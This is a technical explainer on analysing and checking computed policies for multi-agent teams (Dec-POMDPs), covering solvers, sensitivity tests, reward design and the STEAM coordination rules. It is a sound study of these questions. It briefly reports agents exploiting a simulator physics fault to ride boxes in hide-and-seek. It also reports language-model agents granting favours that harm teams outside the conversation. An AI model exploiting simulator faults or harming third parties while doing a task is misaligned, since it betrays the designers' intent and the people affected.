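4. If no listed trigger has occurred, the program fills in the action that the original rule prescribes.
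5. Once the policies are complete, it calculates the expected reward of each and returns the best.

The original rule is always among the candidates, so the result scores at least as high as the original in the model. If the two score the same, no other response to the listed triggers would score higher, given everything else the rule does.

Shortening or lengthening the list locates the faulty decision. Nair and colleagues tested the second and third failures separately and traced STEAM's fault to the third. The companion paper also tested the first failure. The returned policy is easy to read. With five steps and one trigger, it is a row of five yes-or-no answers, and "yes, yes, yes, no, no" means that a replacement is no longer worthwhile after the third step.

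Testing triggers one at a time can miss mistakes that only matter in combination. Suppose that changing the second response alone gains nothing, changing the third alone gains 3 and changing both gains 5. The second response was right under the old rule but is wrong once the third has been corrected. Nair and colleagues' benchmark can expose such a combination because it optimized the responses to all the failures together.

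The responding agent must also be able to detect the trigger. The published procedure checks for a trigger in the whole team's observations, but a transport that did not notice a crash cannot respond to it.

The more serious limitation is that the program changes actions only at moments when a listed trigger has occurred. It would miss a team that sends out an extra scout before anything has gone wrong. It would also miss the watching escort if the only trigger were "the radar is gone", because the late message comes one step afterwards. An analyst could add the trigger "the transport is still flying low one step later", but only after thinking of the strategy. The procedure is therefore poor at discovering new decisions, though it is good at correcting those that designers already know about.

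### What the restriction saves

Even in a small problem, this takes far fewer evaluations than checking every joint policy. With two agents, two actions, two possible observations and five steps, each agent has 2³¹ policies, as in the earlier example of role choices, so the team has 2⁶² joint policies. If the response to a trigger may depend only on the step at which it occurs, one trigger needs 2⁵ evaluations, and three triggers with separate responses need 2¹⁵.

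| What the search may change | Policies with 5 steps | Policies with 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Response to one trigger | 32 | 64 |
| Responses to three triggers | 32,768 | 262,144 |
| Every action | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

At a million evaluations per second, the three-trigger search with five steps would take about 0.03 seconds, and the full search would take about 146,000 years. Real evaluations are slower because the worst-case time to evaluate a single policy also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

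### How far current solvers reach

Modern exact solvers avoid enumerating every policy, many by using a form of A\*, a search method that builds a policy piece by piece. For each unfinished policy, the solver calculates an upper bound on the reward that any completion of it could earn. It extends the policy with the highest bound first, and it can discard an unfinished policy whose bound is below the reward of a complete one. Solvers often calculate this bound by assuming that the agents will learn some of each other's observations, since extra information cannot lower the best reward a team can achieve.

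The original multi-agent version of A* fixes the actions for all agents and all histories of a given length at once. In Dec-Tiger, with three actions and two observations, that gives 6,561 possible extensions after two observations. The method in Koops (2024), *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, fixes one action for one agent after one history at a time, so there are never more than three possible extensions. Reaching a complete policy takes many more steps, but the program can drop a bad partial policy before working out the rest. It also groups histories that don't need to be told apart. If both tiger agents have only listened, for instance, the order of the sounds doesn't matter, so an agent's 512 possible histories after nine sounds reduce to ten possible counts of "left".

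Al-Husseini and colleagues describe this solver as the state of the art. They ran it on a desktop computer with a limit of 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | Longest horizon solved in their tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 steps | 271 seconds |
| Fighting fires in three houses | 5 steps | 29 seconds |
| Box pushing | 4 steps | 18 seconds |
| Mars rovers | 6 steps | 4 seconds |
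| Medical evacuation | 8 steps | 156 seconds |

Box pushing ran out of memory at five steps. Dec-Tiger took 6 seconds with nine steps and 271 with ten, which shows how abruptly these limits arrive. (The best score also falls, from 15.57 to 15.18. The agents must act at every step, and each round of listening subtracts 2, so a longer mission can be worth less.)

Larger problems need solvers that give up the guarantee of finding the global optimum. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which only the starting situation is uncertain and every action then has a fixed result. Its solver improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. It handled two robots on a road network with 14 roads that might be blocked, a model with over 10 million states, in about 28 minutes. An older exact program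 ran out of memory at ten steps on a version with about 2,600 states, though the paper does not include a test of Koops's solver. On that small version, the paper's solver scored 912.7, while another method that also improves one agent at a time scored 918.4, so the paper's solver had not found the best policy.

The road problem in You et al. is a likely place for unanticipated behaviour. They point out that a robot can learn about the roads by watching its partner, which may turn back or circle near a blocked road. They don't measure how much the team's score depends on this inference. Solving the problem again with each robot's position hidden from the other, then comparing the scores, would show this.

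Improving one agent at a time can also leave a team stuck with a poor policy, as it did in Witsenhausen's problem. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives a simpler example in which two agents each choose *a* or *b*. They earn 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b* and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing *a* with probability 0.9, the first agent would earn 0.8 on average from *a* and −8.4 from *b*, so it settles on *a*. Its partner then does the same, and they earn 2 instead of 6.

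To fix this, Sinha and colleagues make the program favour risky choices at first. It maximises the average of e^(λ*X*), where *X* is the reward and λ is a positive number, so rare high rewards count for more. In the example, the first agent switches to *b* once λ exceeds about 0.55, and its partner follows. The program then gradually lowers λ until it maximises the ordinary expected reward. The method still guarantees only a local optimum, and it gives each agent a fixed amount of memory instead of its whole history. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and on several standard problems it scored about as well as the best existing methods.

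The conclusions an analyst can draw depend on the type of solver. If a local solver finds a strategy that scores higher than the rule, the difference is a lower limit on the gap between the rule and the best possible strategy. If it doesn't find one, a better strategy may still exist. In some of these cases, an upper limit on the best possible score can rule out a large improvement. For example, if a rule scores 95 and the limit is 97, no strategy can beat the rule by more than 2. Koops computes such limits for long missions by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps.

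### Reading the policy itself

The direct way to work out what a computed policy does is to draw each agent's policy as a tree and compare branches that differ in only one observation. If the actions that follow differ, the policy uses that observation. In its tree, for example, the watching escort sends a message after seeing a slow transport but not after seeing a fast one.

This quickly becomes impractical. With two observations, a ten-step tree has 1,023 entries per agent, and each robot in You and colleagues' largest road problem has about 1,830 possible observations at a single step. Merging equivalent histories makes the tree smaller without changing the policy. A policy can also be stored as a finite-state controller, as You and colleagues do. This is a diagram of memory states, each with an action, joined by arrows that show which state follows each observation. A controller with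 few memory states is easier to read than a tree, but limiting a policy to a few states can remove the distinction that made it interesting.

A more selective way to read the policy is to compare it with the rule. The analyst lists every history that can occur in which the computed action differs from the rule's, and sorts the list by probability. Suppose the radar stands at position 5 and STEAM would send a message as soon as it is gone. The list for the watching escort then has two kinds of entry. In one, the escort stays silent when the radar goes down, and in the other, it sends a message one step later if the transport is at position 3.5. The analyst doesn't have to guess a trigger beforehand, so this comparison can reveal behaviours that the perturbation procedure misses. It requires a policy from a solver that was free to find the strategy. Some entries will be ties or arbitrary choices,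 which the reward test removes.

### What an agent must know about its partner

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, calculate from the model which facts about a partner a good policy depends on. Even a complete list of actions doesn't show this. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. An agent that knows which class of equivalent policies its partner's policy belongs to knows enough to respond optimally.

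In their simplest example, one player chooses *A* or *B* and the other chooses *C*, *D* or *E*. The team earns 1 for *A* with *C*, *A* with *E* or *B* with *D*, and nothing otherwise. The first player needs to know whether its partner will choose *D*, but not whether the partner prefers *C* or *E*.

For longer problems, their program works backwards from the last step. At each history, it combines the partner's possible next actions with the classes it has already found for later steps. It then computes the agent's best actions and their value, and merges partner policies that give the same results. This way, it doesn't have to solve the same problem again for every equivalent partner.

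Lauffer and colleagues applied the method to a one-bit signalling game and to small, 7-to-11-step versions of the shared-kitchen game Overcooked.

| Task | Classes | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Put an onion in the pot exactly one step after a tomato | 2 | who fetches which |
| The same, with the partner hidden from view | 6 | who fetches which, and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6 |
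| Share a kitchen with one useful central square | 2 | who occupies it first |
| Fetch an onion and a tomato around a central island | 1 | nothing |
| Guess a symbol from a partner's signal of 0 or 1 | 3 | two opposite codes, or ignoring the signal |

The researchers were surprised that cooks in the island kitchen need no agreement on who takes which vegetable, which pot to use or which way to walk round. Each cook can see the other and adapt. In the first kitchen, however, hiding the partner means the cooks must agree in advance on the timing of the tomato.

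A designer can compare these classes with a list of what the agents were expected to need to know. If an item is missing from the list, such as the timing of the tomato, an optimal policy may rely on something nobody specified. In the helicopter mission, a transport that speeds up as soon as it sees the explosion would belong to a different class from one that speeds up only when told. Waiting to see what the transport does is useful only with the first.

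Two partners fall into different classes if their best responses differ at all, even if confusing them would barely reduce the team's performance. The analyst also has to work out what each class means. Lauffer and colleagues provide videos of one to four sample policies per class, a kind of summary, but did not test whether viewers could identify the strategy from them.

### Checking a fixed policy

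Verification checks only whether the policy ever does a particular thing. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the state of the world and the contents of the agents' memories determine the probability of everything that happens next, so the team and its environment form a Markov chain. A program can start from the initial probabilities, update them one step at a time and add up the probability of any event the analyst has described.

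This is far easier than finding the policy. If the two tiger agents each have a controller with five memory states, the chain has only 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 states. The road problem from You and colleagues is harder because it already has 10 million states, and even a few memory states per robot multiply that number.

For the helicopters, an analyst might require that the transport never fly high while the radar works, or that a transport always take over when the last scout is lost. The escort mission's optimal policy should pass the first check, since a transport that flies high past a working radar is certain to be destroyed. The improved policy in the cargo mission would sometimes fail the second, and the program could print a run in which the last scout crashes and the team gives up its mission, leaving the transports where they are. Somebody has to think of the requirement first, but it only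 needs to state what the designers took for granted, and they can write it without foreseeing the strategy that violates it.

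## Is a surprising policy a good strategy or an error in the model?

A verification program may confirm that a cargo team will give up its mission after losing the last scout, but the designers still have to decide whether they want that. An optimal policy is optimal only for its model, so if the designers got the probabilities or rewards wrong, it may not be the best policy for the real mission.

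When a computed policy surprises its designers, there are four possible explanations:

- The strategy is good, and the designers hadn't thought of it.
- The reward leaves out something that people value, such as the lives that depend on the cargo.
- A probability is wrong, or the simulator permits something that the real world doesn't.
- The policy assumes that all the agents know the same model, and they don't.

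Several of these can be true at once, so designers need a separate test for each.

### How small an error can reverse a decision

To test a probability, an analyst changes it and solves the model again. The earlier replacement example shows how much can depend on the result. With a survival probability of 0.9 per step, a reward of 20 and a replacement cost of 12, the best policy gave up when the lost scout had left five steps unscouted. With survival probability *p* and *n* unscouted steps, replacing the scout is worth

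20*p*ⁿ − 12

and giving up is worth 0. With five steps, the expected reward before the cost rises from 11.8 at *p* = 0.9 to 12.5 at *p* = 0.91, where the best policy replaces the scout instead.

| Unscouted steps | Best choice at 0.9 | Survival probability at which it reverses | Change in crash rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Replace | 0.843 | +57% |
| 4 | Replace | 0.880 | +20% |
| 5 | Give up | 0.903 | −3% |
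| 6 | Give up | 0.918 | −18% |

With five steps, overestimating the crash rate by about 3 per cent is enough to make the team abandon its mission. Designers will rarely know a crash rate that precisely. To estimate a rate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.003, they would need to observe about 10,000 steps of flight. With four or six steps, an error of 15 per cent in either direction would not change the decision.

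The model's structure may also be wrong. Nair and colleagues assumed that the crash probability was known and was the same at every unscouted point, so three crashes in a row don't change it. A team unsure of the probability should treat each crash as evidence that the route is more dangerous than it thought, which strengthens the case for giving up.

Near the point of reversal, a wrong decision reduces the expected reward only slightly. If the true survival probability is 0.9 and the team replaces the scout, it loses 0.2 on average. If the probability is 0.91 and the team gives up, it loses 0.5. An analyst who recorded only the reward would call the model insensitive, even though the team switches from continuing the mission to abandoning it. A sensitivity test should therefore record the agents' actions as well as their reward.

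Some decisions tolerate larger errors. In the 2005 version of the cargo mission, the researchers chose the starting team using deliberately wrong numbers and then scored it in the original model. With six helicopters, they could misstate the crash rate on the longest route by −15 to +10 per cent and still get about 3.5 transports to the destination. With larger errors they sent too many or too few scouts, and with a 25 per cent error only about 2.6 transports arrived.

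They also ran this test on the simulated earthquake, where ambulances rescue trapped civilians. When they overstated the probability that civilians' health would deteriorate by 15 per cent or more, the computed plan sacrificed some civilians. A wrong probability can lead to a similar kind of abandonment in the replacement example.

*Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) applies the same test to agents that learn by trial and error. The experimenters moved eight assumed probabilities from their correct values towards the opposite ones (0.8 towards 0.2, for example) without changing the environment. Task completion fell but did not collapse. A stricter measure of success over whole episodes could be more sensitive.

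### Strategies that depend on a simulator fault

A wrong rule in a simulator is harder to find than a wrong number, because the analyst has no list of rules to vary. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by trial and error, and nobody proved their policies optimal.

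After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents also lost 10 if they went too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward referred to boxes or ramps, but after about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

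Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, which they can do even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent grips the box beneath it, the box moves too. A real robot standing on a box would need something outside the box to push against. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

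To test whether the strategy depends on this rule, an analyst could let agents push only when on the ground and retrain them. If they still use ramps but no longer ride boxes, the rule was responsible. When nobody suspects a particular rule, running the policy in a separately written simulator may expose the fault, since the second program is less likely to contain the same fault.

Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward doesn't necessarily change when the team discovers a new skill, so researchers who look only at the score may miss it. They also tracked how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked. Box riding showed up in these measurements as a slight rise in box movement during the main part of the game.

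Whether riding boxes is an error depends on how people mean to use the policy. It is a legitimate move within the game, and Baker and colleagues counted it as one of six stages of strategy, but it would be worthless as a plan for real robots.

*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained AI model that reviews what happened and revises its approach. The agents developed tool strategies similar to those in the 2019 experiment. This is weak evidence that the game alone leads agents to such strategies, since the model's training data may have included descriptions of that experiment.

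### What the reward leaves out

A model's reward function can be wrong even when its probabilities are perfect. McMillen (2009), in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, gives an example from robot football, where teams want to win but a designer might naturally reward goal difference. He treats the team as a single decision-maker that knows the score and the time left, which makes the problem much easier than a Dec-POMDP. At each step, the team chooses one of three styles of play.

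| Style | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

If the reward is goal difference, the best policy always plays balanced. Over 120 steps, it wins 44.2 per cent of games and loses the same share.

McMillen instead gives the team 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is a threshold reward, because it depends only on whether the final total passes a fixed value. He adds the score and the remaining time to the state, assigns rewards to the final states and works backwards one step at a time. Under the resulting policy, the team attacks when it is behind late in the game and defends when it is ahead. It wins about 50 per cent of games and loses 35 per cent.

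At the last step, a team that is one goal behind attacks because this gives it a 25 per cent chance of a draw, compared with 5 per cent if it plays balanced. It will probably concede instead, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. An observer who judged the team by goal difference would think it had made a mistake, because it chose the style with the worst average.

McMillen's robots had already followed hand-written rules of this kind in a 2005 competition, so the behaviour did not surprise him. His example shows that unsurprising policies also need checking, because playing balanced throughout looks sensible but is optimal only for a reward that does not match the team's aim.

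A threshold can also make a team give up. Once a team is too far behind to recover in the time left, every style of play earns the same reward, and the solver may choose any of them. If a cargo mission earned its reward only when three loads arrived, and one of its three transports were lost, the other two would have no reason to continue, even if people at the destination badly needed two loads. A small reward for each load delivered would correct this.

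To test the reward, designers can describe the possible outcomes to the people affected, without saying which policy produces each, and ask which they prefer. In the five-step example, designers could ask whether a 59 per cent chance of delivering two loads is worth giving up a third load and risking another crash. If people consistently prefer the outcome that scores lower in the model, the reward omits something they care about.

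The omission can be tiny. Suppose that a failed mission carries an extra penalty *F*. Replacing the scout is then better than giving up if

*p*ⁿ(20 + *F*) > 12

At a survival probability of 0.9 with five steps left, a penalty for failed delivery above about 0.32 would reverse the decision. That is less than 2 per cent of the reward for success, so almost any harm from a failed delivery beyond the loss of the reward would be enough. With six steps left, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.6.

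*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) gives three reasons why rewards are harder to design for several agents than for one. It is often unclear which agent caused an outcome, each agent's learning changes the problem for the others, and individual and collective interests may conflict. Interests do not conflict in a Dec-POMDP, where all agents share one reward, and the changes caused by learning matter less if a solver computes all the policies together. But an analyst explaining a failed mission still has to work out which agent's actions mattered.

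A shared reward can also omit people outside the team. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for other agents, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. Among the favours designed to carry this risk, 43.9 per cent caused harm. A penalty for harmful favours reduced this to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

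The experimenters also tried an automatic check that reported downstream errors. The results suggest that agents with this feedback can keep granting favours while finding safer ways to carry them out. These agents do not follow computed optimal policies. An optimal policy would respond to such feedback only if the reward penalised the harm, because otherwise avoiding the harm would not increase the reward.

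### When agents plan from different information

A joint policy computed before a mission already accounts for private observations. Problems can arise if each agent recomputes the plan during the mission and assumes that the others have the same information. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) illustrates this with two agents looking for fires on a grid.

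Both agents start in the top left corner of a two-by-two grid and can go right or down. They want to inspect the cell they are less certain about. Suppose the right-hand cell initially had a 50 per cent chance of burning and the lower cell 80 per cent (these probabilities are invented). Each agent has privately received a reading of "empty" for the right-hand cell from a sensor that is correct 75 per cent of the time. One reading lowers that cell's chance of burning to 25 per cent, which is slightly less certain than 80 per cent, so both agents go right. But the two readings together lower it to 10 per cent, which is more certain than 80 per cent, so the agents should have gone down.

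The agents here coordinate perfectly but still choose the wrong action. In Shimron and Indelman's method, each agent considers what its partner might have seen and finds the best joint action for each possibility. It chooses the action most likely to be best if that probability is high enough, and otherwise asks to exchange data. It also repeats the calculation from the partner's point of view to estimate how likely the partner is to choose the same action.

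On a four-by-four grid, agents that planned from their own data alone chose inconsistent joint actions half the time. The new method reduced this to a quarter, with about one-eighth of the communication needed to share everything. Judged with all the data, its average score was −7.45, compared with −7.57 for planning alone and −7.44 for full sharing. The reported spread of about 0.4 is larger than the differences between these scores, so those differences are uncertain despite the improvement in consistency.

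Agents can also disagree about the model itself. Suppose the transports in the five-step example could fly home once they decided to give up. The transport that has to replace the scout believes the survival probability is 0.91, so it makes the switch. The other two believe it is 0.9 and leave. The team incurs the cost of 12 and delivers nothing. If all three had shared the same wrong estimate, the team would have lost at most about 0.5.

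An analyst can test whether a strategy depends on the agents sharing the same model by giving each agent its own copy, changing one copy slightly and letting each agent compute its policy. The analyst then runs the team in the original model and compares its score with that of a team whose copies all contain the same change. If the score is much lower when only one copy is changed, the strategy depends on a shared model. All the agents should use the same solver and random seed, because otherwise they could fail by settling on different arbitrary conventions.

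### Should designers correct the reward or keep the strategy?

Designers who dislike a computed strategy can adjust the reward until that strategy is no longer optimal. This can be reasonable, because people rarely write down everything they value, and their discomfort may be the first sign that the reward omits something. If a team abandons its cargo and everyone who depends on that cargo is appalled, the designers should probably change the reward.

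But a designer who keeps making corrections can end up with the policy they had in mind from the start. They can then no longer use the calculation to discover that their intuition or hand-written rule was wrong. A correction may also affect other decisions. For example, with a failure penalty of 3, the team replaces the scout with five steps left, as intended, but also with six steps left, when the new scout has only a 53 per cent chance of getting through.

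In other cases, the experts were wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from machine learning, including exploits and discoveries. One is a move that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a type of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

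AlphaGo's program used the exact rules of Go, and winning was all its designers wanted, so neither a simulator fault nor an objective that left out something they valued could explain its surprising move. It also had no teammate to misunderstand. The case shows that expert surprise is weak evidence of an error, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in a helicopter team's policy, which depends on estimated crash rates and rewards.

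The best evidence about such a policy comes from a test outside the model that produced it. Nair and colleagues used their model to assign fire brigades and ambulances to two fires, then tried the assignments in the separate RoboCupRescue simulator. The assignment that the model ranked first saved six of seven trapped civilians. The one it ranked fifth saved four, and one that it predicted would do badly saved two. The three assignments therefore came in the same order in the simulator as in the model. This supports the model's ranking of starting teams, but Nair and colleagues did not test the decision to leave a scout unreplaced in this way.

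Designers who correct the reward should also be able to justify the new value without mentioning the behaviour they want to remove. For example, they could ask the people who depend on the cargo how much a missed delivery would harm them. They should then use that value in every mission where the same harm could occur. If the strategy is still optimal, their objection to it was probably about something other than that harm.

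By these standards, refusing to replace a scout can be sound in some situations and doubtful in others. With five steps left and no pressing deadline, the decision to give up depends on a 3 per cent difference in the crash rate or a penalty of 0.32, so the designers should not rely on the model until they have better numbers. If there is not enough time for a new scout to fly the route and the transports to follow, better crash data would not change the decision, but a reward for late delivery might.

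## What do designers change in hand-written coordination rules as a result?

Tambe's group mostly kept using the hand-written program to control the agents and used the model to find out what to change in it, although a designer who has checked a surprising strategy and found it sound could run the agents directly on the computed policy. Some changes belong in the team program, which serves one mission. Others belong in the interpreter, whose coordination rules serve every mission, so a change there that helps helicopters might harm ambulances.

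### From program to model and back

Nair and Tambe describe the work as a loop:

1. Developers write the team program but leave open the decision they want to improve, such as how many helicopters should scout each route.
2. They build a model of the mission. Any fact that the program tests becomes part of the state, such as where each helicopter is and whether it is still flying. The model may also need facts that affect only the reward, such as the time of a delivery. Probabilities and rewards come from experts and from data.
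3. They translate the program and its interpreter into an incomplete policy. It prescribes what the agents would do anyway, except at the open decision.
4. A computer fills the gap in different ways, calculates the expected reward of each completed policy and returns the best.
5. The developers copy the winning choice into the program, which runs the agents as before.

Nair and Tambe automated the search but not the model-building, so the loop still takes a good deal of expert time.

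The team program also makes the search faster. A general policy needs an entry for every history of observations, but an agent running a team program acts on its current beliefs, and many histories lead to the same belief. For example, a transport that sees the scouts on routes 1 and 2 crash ends up believing that no scout is left, whichever crashed first, and STEAM's replacement rule depends only on that belief. With seven helicopters, evaluating policies by belief instead of by history was 12 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller under a better rule that also depended on where the scout crashed, because the agents would have to remember more.

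Running the computed policy directly would avoid any loss from translating it into hand-written rules. Nair and colleagues warn in their companion paper that a BDI system may not allow all the flexibility that a globally optimal policy requires. But designers would first have to find that policy, and Nair and Tambe add that people have trouble understanding such policies because they consist of low-level actions rather than plans and roles. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2005) judged in *Conflicts in teamwork* that even their faster programs, which find only locally optimal policies, were not yet ready for building large teams.

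Electric Elves was a compromise between hand-written rules and computed policies. Its 15 to 20 software assistants rescheduled meetings, chose speakers and ordered meals at the University of Southern California for nine months. Hand-written rules coordinated the team, while a computed policy determined only when an assistant should ask its user and when it should decide alone. An assistant might ask, delay the meeting to gain time, and then decide for itself if no answer came. The model covered a single task rather than the whole team, so a computer could solve it easily.

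### What to change in STEAM

For communication, the escort mission points to a modest change. STEAM sends a message if *τ* · *C*ₘₜ exceeds *C*꜀, and it uses the same cost of confusion, *C*ₘₜ, throughout a joint plan. A developer could keep the inequality but look ahead to what the message would achieve:

*C*ₘₜ = (steps the transport would save) × (reward per step)

The developer would also have to estimate *τ* from the transport's distance to the explosion. With both changes, the inequality becomes the locally optimal criterion for this mission and recovers most of the reward that STEAM loses. To recover some of the rest, the developer could add a rule that the agent waits to see its partner's next move before sending anything, if that move will show whether the partner already knows and a short delay does little harm.

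For roles, Nair and colleagues concluded that STEAM should take the replacement cost and the failure rate into account. They did not write out a new rule, but the earlier simplified example with invented numbers suggests one. A transport would replace the last scout only if

*p*ⁿ · *G* > *C*

and enough time remains for the new scout to fly the whole route and for the transports to follow. Here *p* is the chance of surviving an unscouted step, *n* the number of such steps, *G* the reward that the other transports would earn and *C* the replacement cost. In the example, this rule always makes the best choice, because a second replacement is never worthwhile.

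An agent can evaluate this rule almost as quickly as STEAM's, and a person can read it. But developers must supply three more numbers for every mission, whereas STEAM requires only a description of which roles depend on which. Developers can't set the numbers once in the interpreter, because a crash rate for helicopters doesn't apply to a team of ambulances.

### Did the changes reach working systems?

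Two years after the recommendation about roles, Nair and Tambe still printed STEAM's yes-or-no rule and used it in their helicopter experiments, partly because they wanted to improve the starting team without changing the interpreter. Those experiments therefore did not test a better replacement rule.

STEAM's successors were proxies, programs that handle coordination on behalf of robots, people or other software. According to Tambe and colleagues, the proxies combined BDI rules with a decision-theoretic filter for messages and used several methods to allocate tasks. Their overview repeats the finding about STEAM's unnecessary messages, but neither they nor Nair and Tambe report a revised STEAM or a before-and-after test. The evidence for both changes in these papers therefore comes from calculations in the original small models.

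A program called MODERN, which Taylor and colleagues described in 2011, comes closer to the recommended way of deciding about messages. Its agents follow a joint policy computed beforehand but consider communicating only at certain trigger points, which its designers adapted from joint intentions theory. For example, an agent may come to believe that the joint goal is unachievable, and telling its partner would change what the partner does. The agent then communicates if

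*U*_C − *U*_NC > σ

where *U*_C and *U*_NC are the expected rewards with and without communication and σ is the communication cost. This has the same form as STEAM's test, but the agent estimates the benefit from the situation it is in instead of using a fixed number.

Taylor and colleagues tested MODERN on small grids where two agents had to perform a task together in the right place. In eight-step missions, the agents encountered about 2.6 trigger points on average, and evaluating communication only at those points made the program roughly three times as fast. In shorter missions, MODERN scored between 2.5 and 3.4, while two other programs that also make communication decisions during the mission scored below zero.

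One of these competing methods scored exactly −1.20 on both grids, however wrong the model was. Its agents may never have attempted the joint task, so beating it is weak evidence. The comparison also omits STEAM, so it can't show how much the new test improves on the old one.

### Searching for the best starting team

Nair and colleagues applied the whole loop to a different decision: how to assign agents to roles at the start of a mission. With six identical helicopters, three routes to scout and a transport team, there are 84 possible assignments. A computer could evaluate them all, but each evaluation requires following the mission through every combination of crashes and observations, so they looked for a way to rule out most assignments without evaluating them.

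They group the assignments by number of scouts and calculate an upper bound on the reward for each group. The program divides the mission into scouting, transport and bringing in the remaining scouts, then adds together the best possible reward for each part. No team in the group can beat this total, and there may be no team that reaches it, because the best rewards for scouting and transport may require different assignments.

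The program then evaluates every assignment in the group with the highest bound. It discards any other group whose bound is below the best reward found so far and repeats the process with the remaining group that has the highest bound.

| Scouts | Assignments | Upper bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Discarded after the one-scout group |
| 1 | 3 | 4,167 | Evaluated, best reward 1,500 |
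| 2 | 6 | 3,420 | Evaluated, best reward 2,926 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,773 | Discarded after the two-scout group |
| 4 | 15 | 1,926 | Discarded after the two-scout group |
| 5 | 21 | 1,179 | Discarded after the one-scout group |
| 6 | 28 | 432 | Discarded after the one-scout group |

The program finds the best of the 84 assignments, two scouts on the same route and four transports, after evaluating only nine. (Nair and Tambe say that the first round of pruning saves 65 evaluations, but the three groups they name contain 50.) The bound for the one-scout group is very loose because using a single scout leaves five helicopters to carry cargo, which works well only if the scout doesn't crash.

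The bounds in the table come from a shortcut that assumes no helicopter ever crashes, which leaves the program far fewer possible missions to follow. The shortcut is safe only if crashes never increase the reward, which is normally true.

Nair and Tambe measured how much time each improvement saved:

| Team | Faster method | Slower method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 helicopters | Every assignment, by belief | Every assignment, by history | 12 times |
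| 8 helicopters | Upper bounds, by belief | Every assignment, by belief | 16 times |
| 10 helicopters | Bounds that ignore crashes | Ordinary upper bounds | 47 times |
| 5 fire engines, 4 ambulances | Upper bounds, by belief | Every assignment, by belief | 29 times |

For ten helicopters, the 2003 paper reported a 14-fold gain from ordinary bounds and a further 180-fold gain from ignoring crashes. These gains are not guaranteed. In the worst case, the bounds exclude nothing and the program does about twice the work of a plain search.

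Pruning matters more for the rescue mission because its plans are conditional. The fire engines report how many civilians are at each fire, and the plan must specify how to divide the ambulances for each possible report. Nair and Tambe's formula gives about 4.7 million plans for five engines, seven ambulances and five civilians. The bounds cut evaluations about 89-fold, to roughly 53,000.

To see whether uncertainty mattered, Nair and Tambe also chose helicopter teams with simpler methods. A method that ignored crashes put one scout on the shortest and most dangerous route, and about 2.0 transports arrived on average. A model that included crashes but let every agent see everything put two scouts on the safest route. The full model also put a scout on another route, in case the transports failed to notice that scouts had crashed, and about 3.5 transports arrived. The developers hadn't written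 any instruction to insure against missed crashes, but they could add this safeguard by changing a few numbers in the team program.

The best starting team depends on the replacement rule, and Nair and Tambe computed theirs assuming the interpreter would follow STEAM. If designers later change the interpreter to replace scouts less often, they should run the search again. Nair and colleagues suggest alternating between improving the team program and improving the coordination rules. Like improving one agent at a time, this could get stuck if a different team and a different rule are better only when adopted together.

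### The test in RoboCupRescue

In Nair and colleagues' 2003 test in this earthquake simulator, small changes in the assignment had large effects. The top-ranked assignment sent three ambulances and three fire brigades to the first fire and saved six of seven civilians. One alternative sent the same number of ambulances but one fewer brigade, and saved four. The other alternative saved two. Fire damage to buildings was 0.1 per cent under the top-ranked assignment and 1.4 and 8.2 per cent under the alternatives. Nair and colleagues do not report how many simulator runs produced these results, and a single lucky rescue would change them noticeably.

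Nair and Tambe ran a more careful test in 2005, with five fire engines, five ambulances and five civilians at two fires. Three researchers from their university who knew the simulator also chose assignments, with no time limit. Nair and Tambe told them to put saving lives first and limiting fire damage second.

When the five civilians were equally likely to be split 4–1, 3–2, 2–3 or 1–4, the computed plan averaged 1.95 deaths over 40 runs. One researcher's plan averaged 2.55 deaths, while another's came close to the computed plan. The researchers' plans did slightly better on fire damage, but the difference was not statistically significant.

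In the second setting, there was an 80 per cent chance that four of the five civilians were at the first fire. Over 20 runs, the computed plan averaged 1.54 deaths. A plan from the model that assumed full observability averaged 1.98, and one of the researchers had chosen the same plan. The group's own program, which had finished third in the 2001 RoboCupRescue competition, averaged 3.52.

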